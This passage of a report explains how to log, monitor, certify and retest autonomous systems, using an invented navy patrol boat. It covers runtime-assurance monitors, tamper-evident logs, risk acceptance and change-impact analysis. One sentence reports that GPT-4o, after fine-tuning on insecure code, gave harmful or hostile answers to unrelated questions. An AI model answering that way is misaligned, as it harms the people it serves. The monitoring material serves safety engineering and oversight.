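| Operator's display | "Link lost" and an alarm from 14:02:11.0; last camera picture still on screen |
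| Response time | Operator acknowledged the alarm after 9 seconds but could not take the helm |
| Outcome | Link returned at 14:05:40; boat stayed in Patrol and rejoined its route at 14:07:15; no craft came within 100 metres |

Nobody overrode the boat, so this was a transition but not an intervention. An entry for an intervention should also give the distance and speed of the nearest craft and the person's reason for acting. Testers should write down the reason before watching a replay, because afterwards they may remember a danger they did not see at the time.

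While the link was down, the boat could not record what the operator saw or did. Those fields in the record come from the computer ashore, so someone has to merge the two logs, and their clocks must agree. If the shore clock were ten seconds behind, the merged log would show the alarm sounding before the link failed.

The log needs a separate field for what the display showed, because a system can change mode without its users noticing. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. More than a day earlier, the antenna cable of its satellite receiver had come loose, and the receiver had begun estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The only lasting sign of the change was small letters on the receiver's display, and the autopilot kept steering by the estimates. A log that recorded only the mode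 change would have made it look as though the officers knew about it.

The log should record when the operator gives the first helm order, as well as when they first press a button. An operator who takes the helm within four seconds may need another twenty to work out where the dinghy is, so a response time that ends at the button press will make the handover look quicker than it was.

### Runtime assurance

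Some interventions come from a machine. In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified monitor watches an autonomous function and can take over from it. The Department of Defense guidebook describes this as a deterministic "wrapper" around the system under test. On the invented boat, it could work like this:

1. Several times a second, the monitor reads the distance and closing speed of the nearest object directly from the radar, without using the classifier's labels.
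2. It calculates how much room the boat needs to stop, and adds a margin.
3. If there is enough room, it passes the control software's orders to the engines and rudder unchanged.
4. If there is not, it blocks those orders, stops the boat and alerts the operator.
5. It logs the radar picture, the orders it blocked and its own order.
6. The boat stays in Stopped until the operator chooses another mode.

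The second step is the hardest. A monitor that always acted at fifty metres would be too late if the boat needed sixty metres to stop at full speed, and too early if the boat was barely moving. The right distance also depends on the waves, the current and what the other vessel does. The guidebook calls defining such a boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge. It also warns that the monitor makes the system more complex, uses computing power and must itself be verified. In return, testers can try riskier manoeuvres and put almost any algorithm inside the wrapper.

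Each takeover is evidence about both the monitor and the function it overrode. Suppose the monitor stops the invented boat ten times during a trial, and investigators find that the boat was about to hit another craft in seven cases, while in the other three the monitor had reacted to the echo of a wave. The seven cases count against the collision rules and in favour of the monitor. The other three count only against the monitor, and they matter because a boat that stops needlessly in a ferry channel is itself a danger. If the boat nearly hits something and the monitor does nothing, the collision rules and the monitor have both failed.

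When a boat steers well, its monitor has few errors to catch, so a good trial may produce hardly any evidence that the monitor works. Testers can get that evidence by deliberately giving the boat bad steering orders in an empty bay. If they give 59 independent bad orders and the monitor catches them all, they can rule out a miss rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Multiplying the two failure rates may understate how often the boat is unprotected, because the collision rules and the monitor both depend on the radar, and heavy rain can hide a dinghy from it. If the rules fail in one encounter in 100 and the monitor misses one failure in 20, multiplying gives one unprotected encounter in 2,000. But the monitor may miss far more than one in 20 of the encounters in which the rules have failed.

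### Recording what the system perceived and planned

A log of modes and takeovers shows when something went wrong, but often not why. The guidebook therefore recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording a system's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings, and the steps that led to each decision. Investigators can use these records to tell, for example, a coding error from a shortage of training data or a faulty sensor, which is the kind of diagnosis evidence-based licensure calls for.

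Investigators relied on such records after an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. They found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. A log of mode changes would have shown only that the car was driving itself until just before the impact.

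Outsiders can sometimes roughly compare what a system displays with its actual surroundings. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used road-test videos that showed both the street and the car's display, so an attentive viewer could spot where the two differed.

The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that the recording framework is expensive to build, complicates testing, and may produce more data than testers can handle. The framework may also fail to explain an AI component, such as the invented boat's classifier.

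Recording can also slow the system down. The guidebook gives this warning about runtime monitors, but it applies to any recorder that shares the boat's computer. If the navy tests the boat with full recording and then turns the recorder off for service, the software's timing will differ slightly from that of the tested build. It is safer to leave the recorder on, or to repeat some tests with it off.

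### Why counts of interventions mislead

Suppose two testers supervise the same build of the invented boat in the same traffic. One takes the helm whenever another craft comes within 200 metres, while the other waits until 110. The first may log thirty interventions and the second three, while a third tester who isn't paying attention logs none, though the boat is equally good in all three cases.

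Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, identify four ways in which monitoring records can fail as comparisons between systems. The recorded event may not measure the ability in question. The systems may have had different numbers of opportunities for the event, or have worked in different conditions. The people keeping the records may also define or capture events differently. A navy comparing two builders' boats should therefore count interventions per encounter, in similar traffic and under one written rule on when to intervene. It should also search the position data for close passes in which nobody intervened.

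Stopped runs also affect the success rate. In an invented trial of 200 runs, the boat stays 100 metres clear without help in 180 and comes too close in 8. A tester stops the other 12 before their outcome is clear. The boat's unaided success rate is 90 per cent (180 out of 200) if all 12 would have failed, and 96 per cent (192 out of 200) if all 12 would have succeeded. The navy requires 95 per cent, so the trial does not show whether the boat meets the requirement.

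The builder may suggest leaving out the stopped runs, which gives 180 successes in 188 runs, or 95.7 per cent, and a pass. That would be reasonable only if the stopped runs were as likely to succeed as the others, but the tester stopped them because they looked dangerous. The range from 90 to 96 per cent reflects only the uncertainty about those 12 runs. Chance variation in a trial of 200 runs adds a few percentage points of uncertainty at each end.

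### Replaying stopped runs in simulation

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, simulates what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), these simulations can be much more realistic than wholly invented ones, because they use the real movements of the car and everyone around it up to the takeover. The simulator has to predict only the few seconds that follow.

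Suppose analysts replay the 12 stopped runs of the invented boat. In seven, the simulated boat stays well clear of the other craft, and in three it clearly comes too close. In the last two, it passes within five metres of the limit. The simulator is accurate to about five metres at best, so the analysts leave those two undecided. The unaided success rate is now between 187 and 189 out of 200, or 93.5 to 94.5 per cent, so on this evidence the boat misses the 95 per cent requirement.

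The narrower range assumes that the simulated boat handles like the real one, and that the log recorded everything the software was using when the tester stepped in, including the recent track of each object. It also assumes that the analysts can predict what the other skipper would have done. If they are unsure, they can replay each run with several plausible reactions and count it as a success only if the boat stays clear in all of them. A boat may take a minute or more to pass a dinghy, so errors have longer to build up than in Waymo's simulations.

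The navy could check the replays at sea by repeating some of the stopped encounters with an uncrewed inflatable dinghy and letting them run to the end. In any case, the file should give both the original range and the narrower one, so that a reader who distrusts the simulator can use the original.

### California's disengagement reports

Under regulations dating from 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements annually. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) quotes the state's definition, which covers cases where the technology fails or where safe operation requires the test driver to take "immediate manual control". The rule did not clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation", so companies could apply it differently.

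The reports were also hard to analyse. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* examined more than 2,500 disengagements reported for 2021 and found the descriptions often ambiguous, because some companies gave much more detail than others. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the reports do not reveal the underlying cause of a failure. They are also likely to under-represent failures of individual sensors, since a company may not report a fault that nobody noticed or that another part of the car compensated for. The best company in 2019 reported 76 disengagements per million miles, but that figure alone does not show how difficult those miles were.

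California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The last full set, announced in February in the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), covers the year to November 2025. It leaves out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and cars operating under deployment permits, so a company's best cars drop out of the count once they move into commercial service.

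California has now abolished these reports. It adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or discretionary and have little to do with safety. When a test driver is present, companies must now report a takeover only if it responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. When there is no driver, they must report cars that become immobilised. They must also report hard braking and the miles driven. The monthly reporting requirement began 120 days after the regulations took effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the effective date as 28 April, so companies have had to comply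 since 26 August.

The new measure removes many irrelevant events but also loses useful information. For each system failure, the regulation requires the time, the place and a description of the cause. The department had once proposed much fuller disengagement reports (California DMV, January 2026). These would have included who started the takeover, what happened next and the software version, which a reader needs to connect a failure to a build.

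Companies also have to judge which events count. If the invented boat's operator took the helm because the boat was turning late, the builder could argue that nothing had malfunctioned and report nothing. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA (2025), similarly objected that draft rules on immobilised cars let companies decide for themselves whether a traffic lane was "active", and that a car waiting for remote help might not count as immobilised. It also wanted mileage for each county and large city, because a statewide total makes it hard to compare safety in different surroundings.

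A navy can avoid much of this by logging every takeover and having someone other than the builder classify each one later. The California DMV requires companies to report every system failure, regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened, and that rule is worth copying unchanged.

### Tampering, gaps and retention

Builders and crews may both have reasons to edit an embarrassing log. To make edits detectable, each entry in the invented boat's log can include a fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in entry 41. Someone who controls the boat's computer could recalculate all the later entries, so the boat should also send its latest fingerprint ashore every few seconds. Anyone trying to hide an edit would then have to change the copy ashore as well.

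This protection is weakest while the link is down, because no fingerprints leave the boat. When the link returns, the boat should send the missing entries, and the shore computer should mark them as late. Numbering the entries makes any gap visible. A gap does not prove tampering, since a power failure can also cause one, but testers should treat that run as incomplete and not assume that nothing happened.

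If the boat sinks, the log may be lost with it. Large merchant ships carry voyage data recorders for this reason. Recorders fitted since July 2014 must keep at least 48 hours of data in a capsule that floats free and a copy in a capsule fixed to the ship.

According to the California DMV, a test car must store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the company must preserve the data for three years. Thirty seconds is too short for the invented boat, because if it first detects a dinghy 600 metres away and they close at five metres a second, the encounter lasts two minutes. Recording only collisions would also leave out near misses and timely takeovers.

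Keeping everything is expensive, since four cameras that each produce ten megabits a second fill 18 gigabytes an hour. The navy could keep all the log entries, which are small, and the full sensor data from every test run. In service, it could keep full sensor data from around each intervention and from a random sample of uneventful hours. Without that sample, nobody could look for interventions that should have happened but didn't. The navy should keep the records for at least as long as any certificate depends on them.

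### What the logs have to prove

People who hold the configuration view want the test logs to prove that the tested build made every permitted transition correctly and no forbidden ones, and the service logs to show the same build behaving in the same way. A strict holder of this view would count all 12 stopped runs as failures, because nobody saw the boat succeed in them, and would put its success rate at 90 per cent.

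In an assurance case, the logs have to support particular claims, for example that an operator takes the helm within 30 seconds of an alert. After giving evidence that the simulator is accurate enough, the case's author could use the replays to report a success rate between 93.5 and 94.5 per cent. Each unexplained takeover is a possible defeater that the author has to answer.

Under the task-based view, the main question is how much supervision each task still needs. If nine of the 12 stopped runs happened while the boat was following a vessel in traffic, the authority might keep an operator watching that task closely and relax supervision of the others. But if a task's renewal depends on a low number of interventions, operators who want the boat to pass may hesitate to take the helm. The authority should judge renewals by how the encounters would have ended without the intervention, and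 tell operators that a cautious takeover will not count against them.

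## Recording deviations and limitations, and who may accept them

The logs from the invented patrol boat's trials show no takeovers in fog because the boat was never in fog. The test plan called for forty runs in visibility below 500 metres, with the operator steering and the classifier labelling other vessels on the screen. The weather stayed clear for the whole fortnight, and the test director agreed to drop the runs. If the file records only that decision, the entry closes when the trial ends, and a year later fog will be missing from the list of open problems.

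### Four kinds of entry

Dropping the runs was a departure from the test plan and left a limitation. The limitation needs its own entry because it lasts longer than the departure and a different official has to deal with it. The file should also distinguish both from cases where a boat fails a requirement or differs from its documents.

| Entry | Example | What to record | Who may approve it | When the approval ends |
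|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the test plan | Testers drop forty fog runs | Planned and actual runs, the reason, and the claims that lose support | Whoever approved the plan | At the end of that trial |
| Departure from a requirement | The boat needs 70 metres to stop instead of 60 | Required and measured values, boats affected, effect on safety | The authority that controls the configuration, after a safety review | After the stated boats or dates, or when the builder fixes the fault |
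| Build that differs from its documents | Hull 7 has a different thermal camera | The part fitted, its serial number, and every run made with it | The same authority | When someone replaces the part or formally changes the documents |
| Limitation of a boat built as intended | Classification is untested in fog | Conditions, evidence, restriction, owner, and condition for removal | The certifying authority, once the right official has accepted the risk | When tests remove it, or when the build or its use changes |

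Confusing defects with limitations wastes effort. If the navy lists Hull 7's camera as a limitation, operators may spend years working under a restriction that a technician could have removed in an afternoon. If it lists the missing fog runs as a defect, an engineer may look for a fault that nobody has shown to exist.

American contractors use one form to ask permission for the second and third kinds. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Preparation of Request for Variance Utilizing DD Form 1694* (2017) replaced an older form for "deviations" and "waivers" and calls both variances. The builder ticks a box for whether it is asking before or after making the item. It also identifies the affected baseline, explains why it cannot comply in time, and describes the effect on performance and other systems. A variance is critical if it affects safety, health, the environment or security,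 and major if it affects matters such as performance, reliability or operating limits. Most others are minor. The variance for Hull 7's camera would be at least major, because that class includes the temporary use of alternate items.

The approval covers a stated quantity, lot, range of serial numbers or set of production dates. The *Request for Change or Variance Form* (2026) that the American munitions maker GD-OTS gives its suppliers likewise says that a change is meant to be permanent, while a variance is temporary and needs a limit. Lots and serial numbers suit cameras better than software, since a builder can copy a faulty file to every boat overnight. A variance for software should therefore name the build fingerprint and a calendar date.

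On the official form, the builder also states whether it has requested the same variance before and, if so, why the earlier correction failed. Repeated approvals can make a known danger seem normal. In 1985 NASA imposed a launch constraint on the space shuttle because hot gas was eroding seals in its booster rockets. A manager then waived the constraint for every later flight, including the January 1986 flight in which *Challenger* broke up and its crew of seven died.

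### Severity, probability and rank

Approving a variance or a limitation usually means accepting some residual risk, the danger that remains after all precautions. The American military standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, dates from 2012. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) describes a September 2023 amendment that added the reduction of civilian harm and made minor edits, and lists no change to the risk tables. DeLuca reported in 2024 that a working group had since found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition would follow if officials approved one. The amended version was still in use in May 2026, when Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre in Tennessee, based its local rules on it in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026).

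Under the standard, engineers determine the level of risk by rating how bad an accident could be and how likely it is. A catastrophic accident could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A less serious accident is marginal if it makes people miss work and negligible if it doesn't.

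| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of a risk determines who may accept it. According to the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), accepting a high risk requires the acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying for a whole service. Accepting a serious risk requires someone at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. The programme manager may accept medium and low risks. For high and serious risks, a representative of the system's users must formally agree first. These steps must be complete before the system exposes anyone to the danger.

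A collision with the invented boat could kill someone, so its risk belongs in the first column. If the engineers call a fatal collision "remote", the programme executive officer decides whether to accept the risk. If they call it "improbable", the programme manager, who may be running late and over budget, can accept it alone. Two honest engineers could easily disagree about which term applies, because the standard defines a remote event as unlikely but possible in the life of an item, and an improbable one as so unlikely that people can assume it may not happen.

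The standard generally treats "improbable" as a probability of less than one in a million, but Arnold Engineering Development Complex adds that a probability has no meaning unless it is tied to a number of hours, events or years. If the invented navy meant one in a million encounters, it would need about three million independent runs without a failure to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. The file should therefore give the period of exposure and the source of the estimate beside the rating.

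### Software whose failure probability is unknown

For software, the Department of Defense standard has engineers rate how much control the software has, rather than rely on probability alone, because nobody can estimate from historical data how often a software function will fail. The five categories range from 1, where the software controls hardware that could cause harm and nothing can reliably detect a fault and step in before an accident, to 5, where the software has no effect on safety. The category and the severity of the possible accident together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing.

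When the invented boat's radio link is down and it has no safety monitor, its collision rules fall into category 1. A collision could kill someone, so the rules have an index of 1, the most demanding, and engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Adding an independent monitor that has time to stop the boat would move the rules to category 2, but the index would remain 1 because someone could still die.

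If a programme leaves out any of the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal assessment for the acquisition executive, who decides whether to accept a high risk. This default is sensible because a programme cannot get a lower rating by knowing less about its software.

Learned software makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose the invented boat's classifier also had an index of 1. A strict engineer could record a high risk because the classifier's behaviour depends on trained weights, so nobody can properly analyse its "code". A more lenient one could review the short program that multiplies the weights, declare the analysis complete and record nothing. The standard allows a service to approve tailored tables, and the navy should settle in the contract what counts as analysing the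 code before the analysis starts.

An acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment, according to a 2012 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association. The standard requires a new acceptance if a new hazard or a higher risk emerges in service. At the Tennessee centre, managers also review high risks every year, serious ones every two years and the rest every three, or sooner if someone modifies the system.

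### Fog and the invented boat

The invented boat is not allowed to avoid collisions on its own when visibility is below two kilometres, but an operator is still allowed to steer it through fog in Remote mode, with the classifier's labels shown beside the radar echoes. The classifier's earlier tests included mist with visibility down to 500 metres, but nothing thicker. If the classifier labels an anchored dinghy as a buoy in fog, the operator might steer too close and hit the dinghy.

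While reviewing the dropped runs, a safety engineer notices this and opens a limitation. The navy responds with an operating restriction that hides the labels below 500 metres, so the operator has to treat every echo as a vessel. The classifier keeps running and logs the hidden labels, so testers can still collect evidence in fog. The table shows the entry in October and in February, after the navy has encountered fog.

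| Field | October: untested | February: tested and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Visibility below 500 metres | Visibility below 500 metres |
| Evidence | None | 20 approaches to dinghies over five days; 6 labelled as buoys |
| Error rate | Unknown | About 30 per cent; plausibly 12 to 54 per cent |
| Restriction | Hide the labels | Hide the labels |
| Owner | The navy's trials manager | The navy's project manager, who can pay for a repair |
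| Condition for removal | Run the fog trials and meet the requirement | Retrain the classifier, then label 59 dinghies correctly out of 59 in new fog trials |
| Next review | 31 March | 30 September |

The restriction is the same in both columns, but an untested condition needs a trial, while a failed one needs a repair or a permanent limit. Writing "not validated below 500 metres" for both hides six failures from the next reader of the file. If a ferry sinks in fog and a commander considers switching the labels on to help find survivors, the commander needs to know whether the labels have never been tried or are known to mistake people's boats for buoys.

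An entry should not change from "untested" to "passed" after only a few successful runs. Ten correct labels out of ten would rule out only error rates above about 26 per cent, so the entry should give the number of runs as well as the result.

The navy can enforce the restriction through an instruction to the operator or through software. The instruction is quick and cheap, but operators forget. Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. At those rates, if the boat made 200 foggy trips a year, the operator would leave the labels on between once every five years and 20 times a year.

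The American standard ranks precautions from most to least effective: removing the danger by design, reducing it by design, engineered safety features, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Where an accident could be catastrophic or critical, programmes should avoid relying on procedures, training, signs or protective equipment alone. Under the stricter Tennessee rules, engineers may not rate an accident as less likely than level C ("occasional" in the standard) when a major precaution depends on a person's action. Under the standard's matrix, an accident that could kill someone is a high risk at that level, so the invented navy would need the most senior official's signature if it relied on an instruction alone.

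The boat needs a visibility meter to enforce the restriction in software. The meter shines a beam into the air and measures how much light the droplets scatter. If it can read 20 per cent too high, the software should hide the labels at any reading below 600 metres. The software should also hide them when the meter fails. The meter measures only the air around the boat, so the operator still needs an instruction for a fog bank that may lie 300 metres ahead. Adding the meter and its software also creates a new build, which testers have to check. The navy could reasonably use the instruction for a few months, with a fixed end date, while the builder prepares the software.

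### What DoDM 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense manual requires the test team to record the issues it discovers, so that later plans can take them into account, and to document unexpected or emergent behaviour. It also requires test organisations to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment.

The manual's integration rules cover AI models built into a larger system. They require testers to evaluate the consequences of possible errors, deficiencies and vulnerabilities, and to characterise emergent behaviour and "negative test results" as the system learns and changes. "Negative test results" may not mean every failed test, since the glossary defines negative testing as deliberately giving software invalid or unexpected inputs. A file should include both failed tests and the results of negative testing. The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users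 can predict the system's actions when it leaves its expected performance envelope, such as when the invented boat meets an unexpected fog bank.

Limitations go into model cards. The manual does not require a limitation to have an owner, a review date or a condition for removal, so a programme could satisfy the manual by writing "not tested in fog" on a card and never revisiting it.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves exceptions to the manual and departures from its procedures, but only for systems on the office's oversight list. The manual does not name an approver for other systems. This omission matters more now that the list has shrunk. A navy can avoid the problem by naming an approver in the test plan, preferably someone who is not responsible for the schedule.

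### The Patriot losses of 2003

A well-known weakness can still cause deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

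The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the American defence secretary, identified three main weaknesses. The equipment that aircraft and batteries use to identify each other as friendly performed very poorly. Batteries also received too little information from other radars and command posts, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were only nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

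Only the first weakness was clearly known beforehand. Many training exercises had shown the identification equipment performing badly, and the board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The second was partly a false assumption, since people tended to believe the systems already shared their data. The third was a limitation of a system that worked much as its designers intended, but in conditions they had not designed it for. Patriot did well by its main measure. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties.

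The British findings overlap with these. According to The Register (2004), a report by the defence minister Ivor Caplin blamed a "system error" linked to the failure of the identification system. It also described inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

The exercise results did not prevent the deaths because they led to neither a sufficient repair nor a restriction strong enough to make up for the lack of one. After the war, the board recommended repairing the equipment and adding protection such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a mistake with a one-in-a-million chance per observation could be expected to happen more than once.

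The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not show whether any official had formally accepted the identification risk before the war. If the weakness had been assigned to a named owner and reviewed every year, that owner would have had to explain each year why it remained, but might still have lacked the money to fix it.

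More recently, in August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents involving uncrewed boats in US Navy trials. In one, a boat stalled and another ran into it. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The different test-safety rules that CNAS wants for uncrewed vehicles would have to account for the people working alongside them. The towing accident also suggests a missing entry for the invented boat. Its mode diagram has no mode for being towed, so the navy should forbid towing until someone has physically disconnected the engines from the software.

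### When the list is too long to read

One objection to recording deviations and limitations is that nobody will read the record. In July 2017 an Air Canada airliner approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four other aircraft were waiting, and climbed away only at the last moment. The parallel runway was closed and dark, and the pilots mistook the taxiway for their assigned runway. Page 8 of their 27-page briefing included a notice of the closure, but neither pilot remembered it during the approach.

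The file should contain every limitation, even if there are eighty. Engineers and the certifying authority need the full list, partly because the number of entries is informative. If forty of the eighty concern darkness, the boat is probably not ready for night patrols. An operator who receives all eighty before a patrol will remember a few of them, and perhaps not the important ones. The operator needs only the limits that call for action on that patrol. Software can enforce many of the others, and the screen can show a warning when one becomes relevant, such as when visibility starts to fall.

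The navy can also test whether the short list works. It could brief twenty operators in the usual way, put each in a simulator, introduce fog after an hour and count how many switch the labels off. If only twelve do, it should not treat the instruction as an effective restriction, even if every operator has signed to say they read it.

### Accepting known gaps

The three views differ more over Hull 7's camera than over the fog. Someone who holds the configuration view would accept the fog restriction, because it keeps the boat within the conditions of its tests. But they would keep Hull 7 in harbour until it had repeated the tests that depend on the camera, because the camera makes it a different boat from the one tested, and a signed variance does not supply the missing results.

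A defender of assurance cases would let the builder argue that the two cameras are equivalent, for example by comparing their pictures of the same dinghies at dawn. The case would describe in words any remaining defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), so that the official who accepts the risk can see them. Arguing equivalence could save weeks of trials, but the builder chooses the comparison and wants the boat in service, so the navy should have someone independent look for conditions in which the cameras might differ.

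Under the task-based view, the authority would ask which tasks use the camera. It could allow Hull 7 to follow a drawn route in the middle of the day, when the boat does not rely on its thermal camera, but not near sunrise and sunset. Each gap would have a date by which the navy must close it or give up the task. The authority could keep extending that date, as NASA kept waiving its launch constraint. Requiring a more senior official to approve each extension would make that harder.

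The navy could use its own records to judge how far to trust such arguments. Whenever a trial closes an "untested" entry, the navy could record what the engineers had predicted and whether the boat passed. If 38 of 40 conditions turned out as predicted, the authority would have some reason to accept well-argued gaps in similar conditions, but if only 25 did, it should insist on tests first. The navy would have to choose some of the 40 at random, because engineers may otherwise test the conditions they expect the boat to pass.

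## When a change makes earlier evidence invalid

Suppose the builder of the invented patrol boat fixes the fog problem by retraining the classifier on thousands of foggy pictures. In new trials the retrained model labels all 59 dinghies correctly, and the navy closes the limitation. But the boat uses the same classifier in clear weather. Build A, which has the old model, passed all 299 of its daylight collision-avoidance runs, and none of these has been repeated on Build B, which has the retrained model. The retraining therefore puts this result and many others in the file in doubt.

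### Tracing what a change affects

Change-impact analysis means working out which evidence still holds after a change. On the invented boat, it could work like this:

1. Engineers compare the two builds and list every item that differs, including any that nobody meant to change.
2. For each item, they list the components that use its output, then the components that use those outputs, until they reach the rudder, the engines or the operator's screen.
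3. They follow the file's links to the claims that depend on those components, and to the runs behind each claim.
4. They decide whether each run still counts or needs repeating, and whether the change calls for new scenarios.
5. They repeat the affected runs, along with a random sample of the runs they judged unaffected.

The random sample tests the engineers' analysis. If a run they judged unaffected gives a different result because of the change, they have missed a connection and may have missed others. The authority can also count such misses over several years. If 300 sampled runs produced none, it would have good reason to trust the same engineers' next analysis of a similar change.

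| Change to the invented boat | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the operator's chart | How soon the operator notices a warning | Handover trials |
| Boat starts its turns at 300 metres instead of 250 | Every avoidance manoeuvre, and how often the boat stops following a vessel | Collision runs; following runs in traffic |
| New chart edition | Routes through the areas that changed | A check of each affected route |
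| Retrained classifier | Every label, and every function that uses labels | Collision and following runs; trials of the labels shown to the operator |

None of these changes affects the evidence that the engines and rudder can complete a turn in time.

An update can disturb connections that involve people, which engineers can easily overlook. Analysts can look for these connections using system-theoretic process analysis. They map what controls each part of a system and what feedback it receives, then ask how each command could cause harm by being absent, unwanted, badly timed or the wrong length. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes a team that used this method on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including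 unclear handovers between person and software, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

### Why retraining is harder to contain than an edit

An engineer who edits one of the invented boat's collision rules can see which lines changed and search for every function that calls the edited code. The effects are often limited to those functions, but not always. In January 1990 a small mistake in an update to AT&T's telephone switches caused one switch after another to reset, and about half the calls on its American long-distance network failed for nine hours.

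Retraining can change weights throughout a network, and most of them may influence the label for any picture, so engineers have no list of affected situations to check. The overall score does not identify those situations either. Suppose the old classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the new one labels 970 correctly. The new classifier may have corrected 40 mistakes and made 20 new ones. If those 20 are all pictures of wooden dinghies, the boat may have become more dangerous even though the classifier's score improved. The file should therefore list the pictures that only the old classifier labelled correctly.

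Wood and Hamilton (2026) warn in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to work out. In an extreme case from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. The invented boat's classifier can only choose among types of vessel, so its possible errors are much narrower, but they could also occur in conditions other than fog.

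### When code isolation justifies less retesting

Code isolation separates safety-critical software from the rest, so that testers can check a non-critical change with a short set of tests. The Department of Defense guidebook expects this to speed up most software changes, but it requires a modular design and costs more to set up. For the invented boat, a short set of tests would be justified only if:

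- the changed program cannot alter the memory or files of a critical one;
- it cannot take processor time or network capacity that a critical program needs;
- no critical function relies on its output, either directly or through a person;
- testers have tried to break the separation, and the update has not changed it.

Suppose an update to the boat's weather display gradually uses up the computer's memory. If the collision-avoidance program shares that memory, the boat may turn late. If each program has a fixed allowance, the display freezes but the boat still turns on time. However, the operator may use the display to decide when to bring the boat home, so a wrong forecast could still cause harm even if the programs are properly isolated.

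Isolation helps much less with the classifier. It can stop a crash in the classifier from spreading, but the collision rules need the classifier's labels, so a wrong label reaches them through an interface that isolation allows. An independent monitor could limit the harm.

According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. A team can apply that rule only if it has already decided which functions are safety-critical.

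### The retesting rules in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover the unarmed boat, but a navy could adopt its rules for retesting. The 2023 version, which appears to be still in force, applies these rules to changes made after initial operational testing. Testers must check that a change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools whenever feasible. They must also identify any new "operating states" and other relevant changes.

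An operating state reflects the system's status, and a state transition matrix describes how the system can move between states. On the invented boat, these correspond roughly to the modes and the table of permitted changes between them. An update that added a mode for being towed would create a new state, and one that let the software start Follow mode by itself would change the matrix. Under the directive, a new or revised state needs its own additional tests, and a change to the matrix may require another operational test of the whole system.

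The 2012 edition explicitly called for a regression test and required it to identify changes in the matrix. The current text instead calls for the "best-available" means and methods, which allows for better techniques but also for disagreement about which tests are enough.

Both versions have a weakness when a classifier is retrained. Retraining could change how the boat behaves in every mode and transition without changing the modes and transitions themselves. The general check on safety features would still apply, but a programme that looked only for new modes would miss the change. The extra tests for new states also take place "as directed by" the Pentagon's operational test office, which has lost most of its staff. The military services have a separate duty to test changes, even if that office gives no direction.

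### Sixty runs of build B

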